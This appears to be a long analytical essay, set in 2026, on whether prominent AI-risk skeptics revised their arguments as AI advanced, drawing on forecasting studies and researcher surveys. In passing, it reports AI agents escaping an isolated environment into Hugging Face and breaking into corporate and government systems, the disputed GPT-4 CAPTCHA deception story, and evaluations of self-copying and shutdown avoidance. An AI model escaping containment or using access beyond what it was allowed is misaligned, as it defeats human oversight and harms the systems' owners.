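| Prediction of January 2018 | Date he gave | His view in 2026 |
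|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Correct: language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into obvious patterns | Laboratory version no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic: the fluency came, the lasting memory did not |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory version no earlier than 2026, affordable product no earlier than 2035 | No demonstration yet, and the product dates are in danger |
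| AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks (2026) answers "No and yes" to the question of whether he foresaw language models in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He had predicted that something big would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that its key paper would already exist, and the paper behind language models had appeared in June 2017. But he had "no idea it would be LLMs", and at the start of 2023 he still thought the next big thing might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. When he lists what surprised him and what he missed, he writes about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions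 and 582 times eight years later.

He may be giving himself too much credit in the first row of the table. He had predicted something beyond deep learning, but language models are deep learning on a larger scale. He says himself that they are built on the same kind of networks with many more layers. In a 2018 reply to a comment, he explained that he didn't expect deep learning to disappear, only that the hype would move to a new "poster child". On that reading he was right about the timing of the excitement, but he did not predict that the existing method, made larger, would produce fluent conversation and working code.

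In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks also uses a grade he calls "hemming and hawing" when something he thought would take much longer appears to have happened, but companies have delivered less than they promised. His main example is driverless taxis, since remote staff still tell the cars what to do when they get confused, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. Such a grade could protect a forecaster from almost any failure, but Brooks has not always used it that way. For his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach fifty big US cities before 2028, he agreed to count taxis with remote helpers, which made it easier for him to be wrong, and he still expected to be right.

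All the open predictions in the table concern machines that operate in the physical world and retain memories from one day to the next. On this scale, an AI that solves major open problems in mathematics can rank below a mouse. Robots have lagged behind, and Brooks is better placed than most to say so, having co-founded a company that put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. But most people who fear catastrophe think human-level AI doesn't need a body, so Brooks is measuring progress toward a different goal.

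Brooks most recently stated the timeline premise in August 2026, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, where he separated four speeds that he thinks people confuse. By his account, a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Hype spreads far faster. Adoption at scale takes twenty years or more even for software, and reshaping the economy takes about a human lifetime. When a reader asked whether generative AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake, as people had in all his earlier examples.

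Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will replace most workers by 2030, but a weaker reason to doubt that people could lose control of AI, because a company's most capable system could be dangerous before any other business has bought it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face from an environment meant to isolate them.

Brooks's main reason has not changed, so nobody can accuse him of finding a new one to save his conclusion. It is harder to say whether his estimate has changed, because he dismissed the danger without ever giving a probability, and neither of his posts from the summer of 2026 mentions catastrophe. If he is wrong about the dates, he can still use the 2017 argument about gradual change, though he has done little to develop it since.

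### Yann LeCun

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued, like Pinker, that intelligence doesn't supply its own goals and that people's urge to dominate comes from evolution. They reasoned that AI never went through natural selection, so it never needed a survival instinct. Much of their evidence came from other animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear ranking, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador took this to suggest that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

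The argument does not depend on when human-level AI arrives. Their worst case is a third world war between armies of superintelligent robots that remain under human command. The two men rejected the idea of an accidental takeover but allowed for an enormous disaster that people cause on purpose. An estimate of the total risk as they saw it would need a separate figure for deliberate disaster.

In June 2023, three months after the release of GPT-4, LeCun spoke in Toronto at the Munk Debate, a public event on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Griffiths (2023), the moderator, interviewed all four speakers beforehand. LeCun said that the public had been more surprised than researchers, who had seen the important advances two or three years earlier. He granted only that very large models had "properties that are somewhat unexpected but not entirely surprising".

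LeCun gave no date for human-level AI in the interview, but his two debate opponents described his view. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, thought LeCun had shortened his timelines "a bit". Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, counted him among the experts who thought AI smarter than people could come in just a few years. Debate opponents are not ideal sources, and they differed on how far he had moved, but both said he thought human-level AI was closer than his reputation suggested.

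LeCun's comments on Geoffrey Hinton suggest that the arrival date of human-level AI mattered little to his view of the danger. Hinton, an old friend who helped invent modern neural networks, had started warning the public that spring. By LeCun's account, Hinton used to think human-level AI was 50 or 100 years away, and began to worry about the consequences only after deciding it was more like 20. LeCun said that others had been thinking about those consequences for a long time and didn't share Hinton's opinion that an intelligent system would want to dominate. If that was LeCun's real reason for a low estimate, a shorter timeline gave him little cause to raise it for the very long run, though it should still have raised his estimate for the next few decades.

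He had also argued that people could keep AI under control. Asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe, he told Griffiths, was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe, before engineers had a working design. People would have to build superintelligence, since it would not simply emerge one day, and they would start with systems much less intelligent than humans, which they could run in isolation and switch off. If they found they could not make it safe, they would stop, as they had with nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket. He thought only people with bad intentions had an incentive to build dangerous machines, and that the good people would outnumber them and have more powerful AI.

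LeCun then said that systems like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe". This didn't worry him, because he didn't believe that making them larger would bring them to human level. He bet that they would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable systems that could reason and plan. His confidence about safety therefore depends on that forecast. If language models do reach human level, they will by his own account be unsafe, and the safer design he has in mind will be no protection. Someone who gives that outcome even a 20% chance has to estimate the danger in those cases separately.

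The bet runs until June 2028. Language models have not disappeared, and developers now train them to work through problems in steps. Brown University (2026) reported that in April 2026 LeCun complained that the industry had staked hundreds of billions of dollars on language models reaching human-level intelligence, which he called "complete BS". But if that much money is going into systems he considers intrinsically unsafe, a lack of incentive will not stop people from building them. He can answer that today's systems are too weak to matter, but that answer again depends on his forecast.

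LeCun prefers a design with a world model, a component that predicts the results of the system's actions. The system can use those predictions to plan, and people would set the objectives its plans must satisfy, including limits on what it may do. He told Griffiths that nobody had built this solution, so nobody knew whether it worked. A moment later he said he had a solution and so was not worried. He was using an untested design, which an engineer may reasonably be hopeful about, as a reason for having no worries at all.

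At Davos in January 2026, LeCun explained the success of language models by saying that "language is easy". They can pass the bar exam and write code, he said, but they don't deal with the real world, which is why nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself everywhere (Fortune, 2026). He gave this explanation after the models had succeeded, so it could be an excuse, but it does yield a prediction. If he is right, companies that rely on language models will keep failing to produce useful home robots. Brooks has made the same prediction for much longer.

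LeCun added a different sort of argument in May 2026. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) quotes him calling talk of extinction "extremely destructive" because some high school students have become depressed after reading that AI will end humanity. That may be a good reason for public figures to choose their words carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether they are right.

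LeCun has made the same no-drive argument for seven years, and since 2023 at the latest he has combined it with an argument about engineering. Even if his timeline changed, it was never his main reason for a low estimate. But a shorter timeline raises the chance of catastrophe within any fixed period unless the other factors fall or are already practically zero. In 2026 LeCun still had "zero concerns", so he must think either that human-level AI would almost certainly not act against human control or that people would almost certainly stop it if it did. An argument from elephants and a design he had not yet tested seem like weak grounds for that much certainty.

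### Melanie Mitchell and the Munk Debate

Mitchell had taken part in a similar event two years earlier, in February 2021, when she debated Stuart Russell on whether the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time. Munk Debates' *Be it resolved* (2021) summarized the skeptical case as being that AI was nowhere close to the human talent for understanding and generalization and might never come close, and that unfounded fears of superintelligence were holding back research into human intelligence. The organizers chose to advertise the timeline premise, though their short summary may leave out other things Mitchell said.

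Mitchell's case in 2023 was wider. She began by attacking the evidence that language models were already scheming. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why it needed help. Mitchell looked into the story and found that GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or even use the web. A person had typed everything in and had suggested using a site where people hire others for small jobs. She thought people were bound to see goals and agency in anything that talks to them, whether or not they are there.

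She then gave Griffiths at least four reasons for thinking that AI is no threat to humanity's existence:

- Language models learn passively from text. They have never had a body or acted on the world to see what happens, so they lack much of what every child knows.
- Today's systems have no agency or desires. They are tools.
- Complex systems are fragile but also resilient. The many layers of institutions and technology in a modern society protect it from any sudden shock.
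- Governments were thinking hard about how to regulate AI, and she was very optimistic about that.

The second of these is narrower than LeCun's argument, because Mitchell was describing the machines of June 2023, while LeCun was claiming that a superhuman machine would have no wish to dominate. Her account of the CAPTCHA story may have been completely right, but nobody could infer from it what a later system might do when it can use the web and hire people without someone typing for it. Companies have since built agents that do long tasks with little supervision.

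The resilience argument draws on Mitchell's own field, since the Santa Fe Institute is a center for complex systems research. It also matters more than the others because she applied it to misuse, which she considered the only plausible route to an existential disaster. She doubted that AI would give a malicious person a new and uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity, partly because any such plan would have to get through so many layers of protection. She said that AI could magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but that none of this would be existential.

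Mitchell and Griffiths meant slightly different outcomes, though. Griffiths had defined an existential risk as the end of civilization, or damage so great that it could never return to its earlier path. In her answer, Mitchell described it as something that would essentially kill off all of humanity. A resilient society could keep some people alive through almost anything and still never recover, so her argument is stronger for the outcome she described than for the one he asked about.

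#### An answer about dates to a question about danger

The motion mentioned no date and no particular kind of AI, so someone who expected human-level AI to arrive in 2150 and go badly should have voted for it. Yet the speakers kept talking about how soon such AI would come. Mitchell said nobody could know what AI would be like in 500 years, "but right now" the systems had no agency. When Griffiths asked whether people might gradually hand all their decisions to machines, Mitchell answered that AI would not become capable enough for that "in any near future". LeCun said machines were not about to take over the world, "at least not anytime soon".

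These replies about timing may be true, but they concern only whether human-level AI arrives within the horizon (A). They leave open whether it would act against human control (B) and whether people would fail to stop it (C), so a listener who heard only these replies could not tell whether the speaker thought advanced AI would be harmless or just thought it was far off.

The other side did this too. Bengio opened by claiming that AI smarter than people could come in just a few years, as though the danger depended on it. When Griffiths pressed him, he said he would be worried even if it were 20 years away, because people would need that long to prepare. That was the better argument, because it would still hold after another decade of disappointing progress.

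A skeptic who bases a low estimate for the next thirty years on timing alone has to be very sure of the timing. If Mitchell had allowed a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2053, she would have needed B and C to keep the risk well below 10%, and the argument would have turned to resilience and regulation anyway. Few people know a fast-moving field well enough to justify putting the chance of human-level AI within thirty years at 1% or less.

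LeCun did at least answer the question about danger. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, an account of the evening, sums up his position as "No, we will keep AI under control", which is a forecast about what people will do. LeCun pointed out that turbojets are safe because engineers put enormous effort into making them so. Someone who said in 1930 that turbojets posed no danger would have been relying on that effort. His opponents agreed that people could solve the problem, but wanted them to admit first that there was one. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about whether to count the danger before or after people work to remove it.

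Mitchell's conclusion stayed the same between 2021 and 2023, and she gave no number on either occasion. She still used the timeline premise after GPT-4, but in a softer form. The 2021 summary had suggested that AI might never match human understanding, whereas in 2023 she mostly spoke of the near future. By then she gave much more prominence to the argument from resilience. One would expect that argument from someone in her field, and Griffiths had asked her directly about complex systems. The record is at least as consistent with her always having had several reasons as with her having looked for a new one.

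### Gary Marcus

Marcus had separated extinction from lesser disasters by the spring of 2023, when he signed the letter calling for a pause but not the statement on extinction. The two choices were consistent because he thought unreliable machines well short of superintelligence could do a great deal of harm. His worries about AI had therefore never depended on human-level AI being close.

Marcus has made many forecasts about AI and, unlike most pundits, he goes back to check them. In *Review of past predictions*, written around the start of 2025, he judged that he had mostly been right about the technical and economic limits of generative AI. In December 2022 he had made seven predictions about the faults GPT-4 would have, and he thought they had largely held for every model released in 2024, with one still undecided. He had also predicted that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would continue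 to have trouble with physics. He was right to doubt Elon Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025.

Marcus also wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had not been sure that OpenAI would raise another large funding round, let alone one that valued the company at over $150 billion. He presented this as a mistake about finance, but it also affects timelines. Language models improved largely because companies could pay for more computation, so a forecaster who expects the money to run out will also expect progress to slow. He counted it as a miss instead of using one of the defenses Tetlock catalogued and saying that nobody could have foreseen such spending.

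In May 2025, the month he debated AI catastrophe with the podcast host Liron Shapira, he thought extinction vanishingly unlikely. By July he put it at "maybe 3%", after watching how Musk was running his AI company. In September 2026, in his essay replying to the television journalist Anderson Cooper, he denied that AI would kill all humans by 2030. The 3% is the only number among these statements, and it covers only human extinction, so it excludes the disasters he has always thought more likely. His denial about 2030 doesn't show whether he still holds to 3% for the longer run.

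If "vanishingly unlikely" meant 1 in 1,000, Marcus's estimate rose thirtyfold in two months. By Carlsmith's rule, he should have thought there was at most a 1 in 30 chance that it would ever rise that high. Musk's ambitions were already well known in May 2025, and Marcus had been following Musk's promises about AI for at least a year. It seems more likely that Marcus's first estimate was too low than that he learned enough in those two months to justify the whole increase.

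Marcus raised his estimate because of a company's bad behavior, while striking advances in what the models could do did not change it. Recklessness does bear on the risk, because it makes it more likely that someone will release a system nobody can control. That is true even if, as a less charitable reader could say, Marcus was readier to act on this evidence because he has criticized AI companies for years.

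By September 2026 Marcus was granting that superintelligence would presumably come and asking how it would then kill every human being. This completely concedes the long-run timeline and leaves his opponents to explain how extinction would follow. The question is fair to ask someone confident of doom, but it is a less effective reply to someone who puts the risk at a few percent, because a small probability doesn't require a detailed plan. The fear behind Marcus's own 3% estimate was much sketchier than the account he now asks for.

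Of the four, Marcus is the least open to the accusation of protecting a fixed conclusion. He raised his estimate when something alarmed him, and he said why. His opinion of the technology hardly changed, and he had little need to replace the premise about timelines, because his low estimate of extinction depended mainly on the premise that humanity is resilient.

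## What surveys and forecasting studies show about skeptics who were surprised

Pinker, Brooks, LeCun, Mitchell and Marcus are too few to show how skeptics usually react when they are surprised, and their fame may make them unusual. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has collected estimates from hundreds of less prominent people, many of whom also think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely.

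### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They made forecasts, tried to persuade each other and could then revise their answers. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. The institute reported that participants disagreed most about AI and that few changed their views. Participants who were better at guessing other people's forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates, but that skill may depend more on understanding people than on predicting events.

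The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction by AI this century depended heavily on when AGI would arrive. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, it more than quadrupled, to above 1.5%, when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. These two estimates are consistent only if the chance of such AI by 2070 is less than 1 in 4, because a higher chance would by itself push the overall estimate above 0.38%. By spring 2026, superforecasters on the institute's expert panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2047 as the median date if so, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047.

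If the superforecasters of 2022 now hold similar views and still accept their own 1.5%, their overall estimate should have risen. Nobody can confirm this from the published medians, because the panel defines AGI differently and may include different people. Its figure for superforecasters, under 1%, is also for a specific outcome, AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050.

### Eight weeks of argument

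For a follow-up study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried participants were all experts, suggested by people in the effective altruism movement, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Both groups spent eight weeks in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median worried participant spent 31.

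| Median answer | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

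"Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy. These estimates therefore leave out a future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines, an outcome that many worried people fear.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed. The worried group's median estimate fell, but not necessarily because the skeptics had persuaded anyone. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

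These skeptics already gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, so their low estimates of catastrophe did not depend on human-level AI being more than a century away. Becoming certain that AI would reach that level by 2100 would raise their estimates by only about a ninth if nothing else changed. In this respect they resemble Marcus more than Brooks.

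The skeptics still expected AI to gain power slowly after surpassing people. Their median answers put more than three centuries between AI that outperforms people and AI that displaces them as the main force in the world. The institute could not fully explain the gap. Some skeptics argued that machines would also need physical abilities, and that many tasks would still require people. This premise is about how soon AI will gain power rather than intelligence, and it could fail in the same way if capable machines gained power quickly.

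The skeptics' estimate of the chance that AI would cause severe harm over a thousand years was close to the worried group's. Severe harm included not only extinction but also outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low human well-being. Many skeptics found their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The institute traced much of the remaining disagreement to broader views about the world. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal to other species. Someone who has held either view since long before GPT-2 is unlikely to give it up after eight weeks of discussion, or because a program writes better code than expected.

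### Tests the skeptics set in advance

The participants also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would conclude that an AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments that this might happen did not persuade the skeptics, but they said they would respond to a demonstration. The highest-ranked questions asked whether lethal technologies would be developed and whether AI would demonstrate harmful power-seeking.

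The institute expected even a good test, the one about METR, to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. To illustrate how informative such tests were, it used the example of a skeptic who starts at 1% and gives a test a 20% chance of being met. That person would go up to about 3.4% if events met the test and down to 0.4% if they did not, so a skeptic could respond exactly as promised and still call catastrophe unlikely.

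The participants concluded in 2023 that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak tests of their catastrophe estimates. AI had not yet begun solving open problems in mathematics, but they already expected that advances of that general kind would not change their estimates much. This helps the skeptics' defense, because a skeptic who said beforehand that such an advance would matter little has not changed standards by keeping a low estimate after it.

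In 2026 agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), but these break-ins don't amount to an evaluator's finding that a system can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Most of the questions remain open until 2030, and nobody appears to have ruled that events have met any of the skeptics' main tests. No one seems to have asked the same 22 people for new estimates since the break-ins, which happened after the journal version of the study, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), came out. Asking them again would take little effort and would show whether skeptics respond as they said they would.

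### How their forecasts of AI turned out

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the 38 were about how AI systems would perform on tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
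|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI progress surprised both the experts and the less worried superforecasters, but it surprised the superforecasters more. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

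Across all the scored questions, though, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Expecting slower progress made the superforecasters more accurate than the experts about hydrogen but less accurate about AI. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple forecast that current trends would continue.

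The institute also checked whether the more accurate individuals were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither skeptics nor their critics can dismiss the other side's estimates by claiming to be better forecasters. But the accuracy scores covered renewable energy and weapons as well as AI, so they are a poor test of whether the people most surprised by AI were the least worried about it. The comparison between the two groups suggests that they may have been, but it rests on only four closely related AI questions.

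In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he had reason to welcome this result, but he also published his own misses. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, found by its AI agents. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given a median date of about 2054 for such a feat.

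In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw this progress in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". He made that remark after the review in which he judged his own predictions mostly right, and the remark should count against his record on what AI can do.

### What forecasters expect now

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more, also moved further. Most people changed their answer by no more than a point, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

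The panel first forecast AI catastrophes on this scale in May and June 2026, so nobody can yet say how its estimates have changed. But the Forecasting Research Institute did ask how the forecasts depended on the pace of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table also includes AI models' forecasts on a similar question, which the institute collected in September 2026 and published in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). All the figures are for AI causing the deaths of at least about a tenth of humanity.

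| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four leading AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The typical expert on the panel estimated that rapid progress would make the risk this century five times higher. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this was because governments and the public would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a larger one happened. These answers are fairly direct evidence against the idea that skeptics can be wrong about timelines without affecting the rest of their argument. A skeptic who now expects much faster progress but hasn't changed their risk estimate disagrees with the panel about how the speed of progress affects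 risk, as well as about the starting figure.

The AI models' forecasts deserve some attention, since the best model equaled superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's standard benchmark in July 2026. The institute reruns the forecasts every week, which may be why Harford later reported a figure under 5% for 2050. However, the four models' forecasts on that question ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model also searches the web before answering, so the models may partly be repeating what human forecasters have published. In an earlier test by the institute, models did much worse on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Harford sees some value in the forecasts of smaller losses, because people can check those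 and may learn something about the larger risks.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It kept almost all the questions the same in the first three rounds, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). One question asks when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

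Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the expected date moved 12 years closer, but the median estimate for extinction or a comparable disaster stayed at 5%. A year later, the date had moved only another five years closer, and the median had doubled to 10%. The frequent claim that researchers shortened their timelines but kept the same p(doom) is therefore out of date, though it was true in 2023.

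The unchanged 5% median was weak evidence of stubbornness. The general question about extinction or permanent loss of human power set no deadline. A researcher who had always expected human-level AI eventually could move its arrival from 2059 to 2047, and the only reason to change their answer would be that people had less time to prepare. Respondents also favor round numbers. If many of them moved from 4% to 6% but wrote 5% both times, the median would not show the change, and a further small rise could later look like a doubling.

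AI Impacts also drew a new sample each time, so a steady median could mean that nobody changed their mind, that equal numbers moved up and down, or that unworried newcomers offset older researchers who had grown more worried. In 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It analyzed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

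The wording of a question affects the answers as much as the sample does. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about automating every occupation, the median date was 2098, 56 years later than when it asked about every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, found that its 2,778 respondents expected human-level performance 13 to 48 years sooner than the previous respondents had, depending on the phrasing, as IFLScience reported. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% said it already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

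Definitions of catastrophe vary even more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Noetel (2026) reported on 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They thought that 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, compared with the forecasting panel's 0.3% for AI catastrophes of every kind. Most of that difference probably comes from how catastrophe was defined. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe in Noetel's study could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Many people who call extinction very unlikely could agree with those experts.

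The 2024 survey shows that low estimates are common among people who build and study AI. According to the figures Hanania quotes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. But AI Impacts did not ask those who gave low estimates what they had believed in 2019, or why.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and those who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried.

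People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may come before the reading. Ignorance also can't explain the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration, who spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could state the opposing arguments and ended at 0.12%. Nor can it explain Pinker or LeCun, who have both spent years arguing against the idea that intelligent machines would seek power. Field's result is more useful as a warning about large surveys than as proof that skeptics haven't done the reading, because a low number in a large survey may come from someone who has never thought about the question.

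### Skeptics who became alarmed

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and supervised Melanie Mitchell's doctorate, shared the early doubts about language models. In June 2022 he described in The Economist how GPT-3 had confidently answered nonsense questions, such as when someone had moved the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt for the second time. He thought there was no understanding behind the fluent answers. A year later he told the podcast Game Thinking that he was frightened and that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had always accepted that machines could in principle match human intelligence, but had thought this too distant to worry about. Now he thought they might soon surpass people.

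The change was less sudden than those dates suggest. Mitchell's 2019 book on AI opens with Hofstadter telling engineers at Google in 2014 that their work terrified him. At the time he mainly feared that simple programs would show human creativity to be shallower than he had believed. His alarm also can't be converted into a probability of extinction, because humans could be eclipsed without being killed. Still, his calm had depended on long timelines, and as one would expect, he became alarmed when he stopped believing in them. Mitchell knew his work well and saw the same systems, but she had other reasons for calm, including the resilience of human society.

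Hofstadter rarely appears in lists of AI skeptics now, and neither does Geoffrey Hinton, who according to LeCun also became worried when he shortened his timeline. This creates a selection effect. If 100 academics had called catastrophe very unlikely in 2019 and 40 of them had since become alarmed, an observer looking for skeptics in 2026 would find only the 60 who had kept their conclusion. The observer might infer that no evidence could change such people's minds, even though it had changed the minds of 40 of the original 100.

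Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some people who were more skeptical about AI takeover have partly changed their views, but nobody knows how many. To find out, a researcher would have to list the skeptics of some early year and follow all of them, including any who later became worried about catastrophe. Counting the people who once warned of catastrophe and have since become less worried would require the same method.

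Selection could make skeptics as a group appear to have replaced their reasons when no individual has. If the people who relied only on long timelines become alarmed and stop being skeptics, those who remain will mostly talk about human control, machines' lack of ambition and the difficulty of killing everyone, as they may have done all along. Selection can't explain a change in one person's reasons, which a reader can check for by comparing, for example, what Pinker wrote in 2015 with what he wrote in 2026.

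## Whether the remaining reasons hold up by themselves

An argument can be sound even if someone adopted it late or strongly wanted its conclusion to be true, so each of the four premises should be judged on its merits. A premise may hold for the next few years but not for the rest of the century.

### Timeline

The skeptics' doubts about AI's mathematical ability have held up worst. Two months after OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

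Software has changed nearly as much. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers each produced about eight times as much code as before they had coding agents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026). Anthropic admitted that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When it surveyed 130 employees in March, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output, and the company thought even that was a little high. METR tracks the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It used to estimate growth of about 3.3-fold a year, but *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a commentary on its revised figures, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year.

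AI research itself matters most for timelines, because AI that speeds up its own development would bring every later advance closer. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their estimate that since October 2025 the company's models had improved on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck ahead. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the findings surprised METR's team. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

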